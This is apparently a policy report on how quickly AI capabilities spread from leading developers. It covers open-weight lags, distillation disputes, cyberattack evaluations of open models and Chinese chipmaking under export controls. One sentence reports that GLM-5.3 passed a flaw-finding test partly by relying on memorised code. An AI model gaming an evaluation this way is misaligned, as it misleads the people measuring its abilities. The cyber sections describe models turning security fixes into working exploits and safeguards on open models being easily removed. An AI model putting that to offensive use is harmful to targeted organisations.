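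The estimates of progress differ by a factor of 20, but the delays differ by only a factor of three because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. Uncertainty about chips has little effect on the delays. Using Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 instead of 1.4 shortens the longest delay to 18 months and leaves the shortest at 6.

A fixed legal limit on training compute loses its effect at a similar speed. If training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, better methods alone would reduce that to 10²⁵ in about 25 months at the lowest rate in the table and in less than 7 months at the highest. A legislature might be able to revise the limit every two years, but probably not twice a year.

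The rate may also change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled what would happen if AI systems did more and more of the research that improves AI. In 49 percent of the simulations, progress kept accelerating without any additional chips or researchers. The speed of efficiency gains contributed more uncertainty to the results than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which could slow progress considerably.

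Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest longer delays for followers with few chips, but distillation and automated research could shorten the delays. A government using this time to prepare would be safer planning for six to nine months than for nineteen.

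## How long AI capabilities stay with their first developers

The lag formula gives a follower's expected wait. Researchers have also measured actual waits by comparing the dates on which different developers' models reached the same level. Most were a few months long, but some followers waited much longer than others for the same capability.

### The replication of GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that customers could use over the internet but not download. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how other developers caught up.

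DeepMind, a sister company of Google, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, and let approved researchers download the weights. Anyone could download a similar model, BLOOM, from mid-2022. In November 2022, Cottier was 90 percent confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was yet available for immediate download.

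Cottier concluded that the cost of computing held developers back most, followed by a shortage of skilled people. Information was a minor obstacle because most methods were public, and he estimated that collecting the training text cost only about $660,000. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million including the earlier trial and error. Meta's equivalent costs were lower, at $1.7 million and $6 million, partly because its newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

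Money could also make up for a lack of skill. Cottier estimated that with $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 in 2022, because other developers would have had too many failed attempts. With $10 million, a developer would have needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. Money did much less to make up for missing skill at the Chinese carbon fibre firms.

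DeepMind and Google already had the computing power and the people. In Cottier's view, they had not realised how useful such a model would be until OpenAI published its results. He guessed that without those publications, nobody else would have discovered this for about another six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. OpenAI had held its paper back for about four months. DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for about nine, so outsiders learned only in December 2021 that DeepMind had overtaken GPT-3 a year earlier.

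### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several tests. Many reports said DeepSeek had trained it for less than $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it had turned into R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It stated that this covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training for R1 at $294,000.

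If DeepSeek had spent proportionally as much on experiments for V3 as OpenAI did for GPT-3, the computing for V3 would have cost about $23 million. Even that may be too low, because Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs.

R1 still seems to have taken relatively little compute. Ho cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and a speculative one of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If better methods reduced the compute needed sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction would take about 15 months, but DeepSeek followed OpenAI in about four. Either the o1 estimate is far too high or DeepSeek gained a lot from knowing that the approach worked.

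### The open-weight gap at the end of 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

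The 93-day gap includes the 29 days since Moonshot released the weights, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. People had to wait 64 days to download a model as good as Fable 5.1. Neither figure is a forecast of when an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with 368 points.

Epoch AI makes the same kind of comparison for cybersecurity. Its index combines about fifteen tests. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says most of them measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), with 160 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

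Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka's three months and Epoch AI's six to seven. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so the model was only four to five months behind then. Epoch AI also published its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

It is less clear whether the gap between open and closed models depends on the subject tested. Open models may be weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks, but CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the opposite for GLM-5.2 in June. It judged the model's general ability similar to that of a closed model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability to that of one released four months earlier.

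The measured gap between open and closed models may depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The public tests probably make open models look more capable than they are, because their developers can train them to do well on those tests.

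| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general and cyber | 6 months and 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private tests | 4–6 months and 8–10 months |

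All these estimates measure from when outsiders first see or test a closed model. Its developer has the capability earlier, as Raschka acknowledges, and may keep it private for months, as DeepMind did with Gopher. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for two months before releasing it, the public waited four months, not two. This adds less to the lag between companies, or nothing, because Moonshot also has its models before it publishes them.

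### Papers, people and published weights

Ho asks how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up with them. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Such a developer can copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, although OpenAI had said little about how it trained o1. But a follower still has to run experiments to find out what works, and then do a training run that may take three months, while the leader keeps improving its models. The leaders also read the followers' papers. Ho therefore doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

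Employees who change companies take tacit knowledge with them, and Cottier's estimate of four experienced people suggests that a few moves can be enough. Researchers have left OpenAI for poorer companies such as France's Mistral. But others move to the leaders, which pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. By contrast, the states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons usually got their scientists back. Ho does not count these moves between AI companies, so their effect on the lag is unknown.

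When a developer publishes a model's weights, its capabilities become available to everyone at the same time. Cottier estimated in 2022 that one computer science graduate with a few months' preparation could run BLOOM independently, for about $240 a day in computing costs. He saw no sign that theft of weights had contributed to the spread of models like GPT-3.

Open models depend on a handful of companies choosing to release them. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and Meta has changed its position more than once. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, the public would wait longer for new capabilities, even though AI would be no harder to build.

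### Distillation

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote in its paper on R1 that it had not done so deliberately, although the web pages it used to train V3 contained text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026.

The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of text, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model.

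In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The director of the White House science office later accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, but published no proof. Moonshot replied that the two models were released only 37 days apart, which was too little time to train such a model, according to the blogger ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*.

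Moonshot's reply is a good answer to the claim that it used Fable 5 from the start to build K3, but a weaker one to the claim that it used Claude's outputs at all. Earlier Claude models were available, and a developer can add training at the end. Z.ai, for example, made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and announced it two months later. The evidence against Moonshot is also incomplete, because Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. American companies also benefit if governments restrict their Chinese competitors.

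Ho thinks distillation may let a developer match broad frontier abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which used distillation among other techniques, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation preserves less ability when the new model is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 percent on a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek distilled it into a model with 32 billion parameters, that model scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent.

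The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. If better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold a year and chips improve 1.4-fold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should be 13 months behind. If distillation cuts the follower's costs fourfold, the remaining disadvantage is 2.5-fold and the lag falls to five months, close to the four-month average that Epoch AI observed. Distillation could therefore explain most of the difference between the expected and observed lags. But fourfold is just one reading of "several", and if better methods reduce the compute needed only threefold a year, the same calculation gives eight months.

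Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so leading developers can slow followers by restricting that access. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies now hide much of their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as a result. American officials tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show which measure caused it.

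### Cyberattacks with downloaded models

Researchers have followed the spread of cyberattack capabilities more closely than that of any other dangerous AI capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

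The open models were also cheaper to use. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The open models' built-in safeguards hardly hindered the testers, and anyone who has the weights can remove them. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected organisation.

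The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in a separate test of finding flaws, the model relied partly on remembered code in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It may therefore be worse at finding flaws in software it has never seen.

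Criminals have started to use such models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were combining automated tools made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The tools searched exhaustively, worked faster than people and cost little to run.

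The NCSC had not seen these attacks exploit any new kinds of weakness, and judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. The tools are also fairly easy for defenders to detect, although later versions may be stealthier. So far, they have mostly reduced the labour needed for attacks that people could already carry out. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to open release.

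Closed models can now do things that may be harder to stop. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run, although its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, one important protection was switched off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra's result in the first half of 2027. However, AISI warned in July that past gaps do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

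### Using the lag to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic tried this in April 2026. Before any general release, it gave selected companies Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes attacks for them.

A study described in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. Each of the 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws per month than expected, a gain of about 120 percent on a base of 29. The gain fell to about 40 percent when the 13 were compared with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, which makes the effect of access harder to isolate, but defenders do seem to have found more flaws during the lag.

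Finding a flaw does not protect users until they install the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Publishing a fix can thus show attackers where the flaw is. Finding flaws faster may increase the danger for a while if updates do not also arrive faster.

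Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, says the main obstacle to automated defence is organisational. A company must make sure an automatic change will not break its own systems, which attackers don't have to worry about. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

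Some specialists think the first developers' lead has already ended. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. On Mantell and Stewart's figures, that was premature, since GLM-5.3 still scored 160 in October against 165 for Mythos Preview. But an attacker needs only enough ability for a particular target. The Australian Signals Directorate noted that cheap open models could reproduce many of the discoveries Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. It called the assumption that attackers lag by many months "no longer safe", according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

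Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use the American lead over China as "breathing room" in which democracies could slow AI development without falling behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and got no clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government can always postpone the slowdown until it is further ahead. Cyber defence has a similar problem, because AISI can measure the lag in months but does not estimate how many months defenders need.

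## How hard it is to make advanced AI chips

Chinese developers match American AI models within months, but Chinese chipmakers are years behind. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, began mass-producing the Ascend 950 in early 2026. Epoch AI rates the chip at about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Advanced chipmaking is probably the strongest technical barrier in AI today, and heavy Chinese spending has not yet overcome it. It is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from technical difficulty and how much from export controls.

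### From design to finished chip

Engineers lay out a chip's circuits with specialised software and send the plan to a factory. The factory builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer. Other machines then etch material away or deposit new material. Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps. The factory then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies.

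The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The shortest wavelength that older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use is 193 nanometres. A factory can still print fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and creates more chances for error. An EUV machine costs around $250 million. It makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, and focuses it with mirrors that take months to produce, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

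An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit beside the logic die and supply the data for its calculations. Packaging joins the logic and memory through thousands of tiny wires. A fault at this stage can waste all the parts in the package.

| Step | Main suppliers | Main Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon |
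| EUV lithography | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | None yet |
| DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Aishengna, at an early stage |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC |
| Making logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, at an early stage |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET |

### Equipment, suppliers and experience

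A follower could perhaps overcome any one of these obstacles, but ASML's drawings would be of little use without Zeiss's mirrors, and the mirrors would be of little use without people who can align and maintain them. Even a factory that buys a complete machine still depends on its maker. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in Chinese factories, the share of dies that work (the yield) would start to fall there within 12 to 18 months.

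Developing machines, materials and processes at the same time also makes faults harder to find. When TSMC introduces a new process, it mostly uses machines and materials that already work elsewhere. If a Chinese factory tries a new process on an unproven machine, a bad batch could come from the machine, the materials or the process. Gilli and Gilli described the same problem in complex weapons.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

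American officials began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. They could not forbid the first sale themselves, because the machine contained too little American technology. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an Amuse on X opinion article opposing new controls, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister instead. The Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

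Chinese manufacturers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories without a licence, which made tacit knowledge harder to obtain. Japan introduced licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's best DUV machines that September. A year later the Dutch government took over US licensing of two older models. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

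These rules left many DUV machines on sale, and Chinese companies bought as many as they could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Only some of these machines make advanced chips. But IO+ reports that China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, so a new ban on sales would take years to affect them fully.

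The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close most of this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a ban on selling immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, anywhere in China. The bill would also put stricter limits on five named companies, including SMIC and Huawei. It originally gave allies 150 days, since extended to about eight months, to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the United States could apply its own rules to their companies.

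The sponsors have also softened the bill's ban on servicing existing machines. Companies would instead need American permission to service them, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The Dutch cabinet wrote to Congress in protest, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposal extremely unwise and unnecessary, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

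### SMIC's process and yields

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes its most advanced chips with DUV machines. Names such as "7 nanometres" are labels for generations of technology and no longer measure any part of a chip, so transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. Epoch AI puts SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million in the same area. An examination of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found that it was denser than SMIC's earlier chips but still much less efficient than foreign ones (described in Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

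SMIC does not publish its yields. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put them at about 40 percent for advanced chips made with DUV, compared with the usual 80 percent. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) repeats a rumour of 30 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process in February.

Small differences in skill can cause a large difference in yield, because losses accumulate over so many steps. A factory that spoils 0.02 percent of its dies at each of a thousand steps ends with about 80 percent working, while one that spoils 0.09 percent at each step ends with about 40 percent. SMIC's process also needs more steps because it exposes some layers several times, so not all of its lower yield is due to inexperience.

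Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve the yield. By the formula, a process that yields 40 percent at 400 square millimetres would yield only 22 percent at 665.

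Estimates of SMIC's capacity also conflict. MForum.ru, citing Nikkei Asia, puts China's 7- and 5-nanometre production at about 20,000 wafers a month, with plans to reach 100,000 within one or two years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast that SMIC alone would reach 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

Either figure seems sufficient for Huawei's current production. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, so at a 40 percent yield it supplies about 28 two-die chips. Making the million or so Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 3,000 wafers a month. SMIC also makes chips for phones and for other AI companies, but this rough calculation supports SemiAnalysis's view that SMIC is no longer the bottleneck for Ascend chips.

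### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI estimates total output by converting each company's chips into the number of H100s with the same maximum speed.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Maximum speed of a leading chip, in quadrillion 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
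| Memory bandwidth of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The real gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software lets customers use more of each chip's speed. The gap is smaller per dollar. If an Ascend costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, the B300 offers, per dollar, 3.4 times as much calculation and about the same memory bandwidth.

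Other sources disagree about the number of chips. The Wall Street Journal reported a plan for 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg had earlier reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, which would make 800,000 chips at two dies each. Even 1.5 million chips would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

Memory is the main bottleneck. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The remaining 750,000 use slower memory, which suits only some of the work of running a model. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

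More memory would not be enough to close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if smugglers supplied Huawei in 2028 with ten times the HBM available from Chinese makers, Huawei would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. By then the weaker performance of each chip would be the greater obstacle. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but probably not to catch up.

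Even a small share of Nvidia's output is a lot of computing power. An H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months, so about 6,500 of them could repeat GPT-4's training in that time. Huawei's production in 2026 is equivalent to more than a hundred times that many H100s. The difficulty of making chips therefore limits how many frontier models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve, but it no longer stops them from building models as capable as those of 2023.

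Huawei is trying to gain performance without finer lithography. Its LogicFolding technique stacks layers of circuits, and the company expects to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It gave no independent performance data when it announced this, according to TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough*. Huawei already sells a phone with a stacked processor, but the first of its Ascend AI chips to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip. An earlier Ascend chip, the 960DT, should be ready in early 2027, nine months sooner than Huawei had planned, the state-run Global Times reports (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

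### China's EUV machine

In early 2025 a secret government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine, Reuters reported that December, citing two people with knowledge of the project. The prototype was much larger than ASML's machines and could generate EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

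Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The team also had parts from older ASML machines. The team's main remaining difficulty was the optics, because it could not obtain systems like those made by Zeiss, a supplier with decades of experience.

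Progress since then has been modest. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing an EUV machine but did not say when it would be ready, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In the same month, Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* described a 15-watt source from the start-up Langdao Silex, which needs another three to five years to bring it to market. ASML's test machines had sources of up to 11 watts in 2012, seven years before the first commercial chips made with EUV. The 15-watt figure may also overstate the new source's usable power, since the company seems to have measured the light before it reached the mirrors, which absorb much of it.

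China has made more progress with DUV. A state-owned company, Aishengna, has started making immersion machines and plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin reports in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need 17 years to replace the 340 DUV machines already in Chinese factories.

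### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Sales in a protected market can pay for research, and factories get practice by filling large orders. Meanwhile, foreign toolmakers lose sales that help pay for their own research.

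The sales figures give this argument some support. SMIC's factories ran at 94 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its profit nearly tripled in a year. In a June survey, 60 Chinese technology executives said their firms planned to raise local products' share of their AI chip spending from 30 to 46 percent within a year (Tom's Hardware, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Huawei says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026 (cited in Hindustan Times).

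But the controls cannot explain all of this growth. SMIC used only 68 percent of its capacity in early 2023, soon after the October 2022 rules, and its profit fell by more than 60 percent that year. Its recent growth came mostly from power-management and other supporting chips, and factories outside China are also busy because of the AI boom. China's policy of replacing foreign chips also began long before the controls. Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) quotes observers who say that the shift to domestic chips will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules.

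The evidence on technology suggests the opposite. People with direct knowledge of the EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC had a similar process. It supplied 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones in 2023, five years after TSMC first made them. SMIC's N+3 process, which reached phones in late 2025, is still less dense than the process TSMC introduced in 2020. SMIC has therefore fallen slightly further behind, but this might have happened without export controls, because each generation is harder to make than the last.

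Export controls have probably both given Chinese suppliers more customers and denied them the machines and memory they need to make the best chips. So far the second effect seems larger for AI chips, but the first could grow as Chinese toolmakers gain experience.

More detailed figures could help separate the effects. If the controls are driving Chinese toolmakers' growth, their share of sales should have risen faster for machines that foreign companies may no longer sell than for similar machines still on open sale, but Bernstein's total combines the two. Yields over time would show whether protected orders are improving SMIC's manufacturing or only increasing its output. Chinese chipmaking can evidently grow very quickly without a ban to encourage it, since China makes about two thirds of the world's ordinary 28-nanometre chips, largely with foreign machines it was free to buy.

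## The chip export controls since 2022

Chinese factories make too few good AI chips to meet demand, so Chinese developers have mostly used American designs. Before the controls began, Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's market for AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In October 2022 the United States began blocking exports of the best of these chips to China. It has revised the rules repeatedly since then, often to close gaps that companies had legally used to get computing power.

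### How the rules measure a chip

An exporter needs a licence from BIS to send a powerful AI chip, or a server containing one, to China and several dozen other countries. It also needs a licence to supply these products anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

The rules measure a chip's power mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

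TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second in theory. The formula starts with a 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip is handling. If a chip can handle several lengths, the one that gives the highest result counts.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion such steps a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many steps, so the TPP is the same.

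Unlike the measure in the 2006 computer controls, TPP counts operations on the low-precision numbers that AI chips mostly use. Like the older MTOPS, it is a theoretical maximum. It also leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits speed when running a large model.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
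| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that July |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Licences possible since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Restricted |

### Chips that stayed under the limits

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 was just above the first threshold and exactly at the second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 respectively but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The slower connections made more work for its engineers.

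BIS closed this gap a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 rule as an attempt to close loopholes while keeping the strict licensing of 2022. BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also set lower limits for chips with a high performance density (TPP divided by chip area), because customers could otherwise have bought many small chips in place of one large one.

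Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under the limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. The H20 calculates at 15 percent of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, so it runs models much better than its TPP suggests. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined calculating speed equalled that of about 220,000 H100s.

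### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

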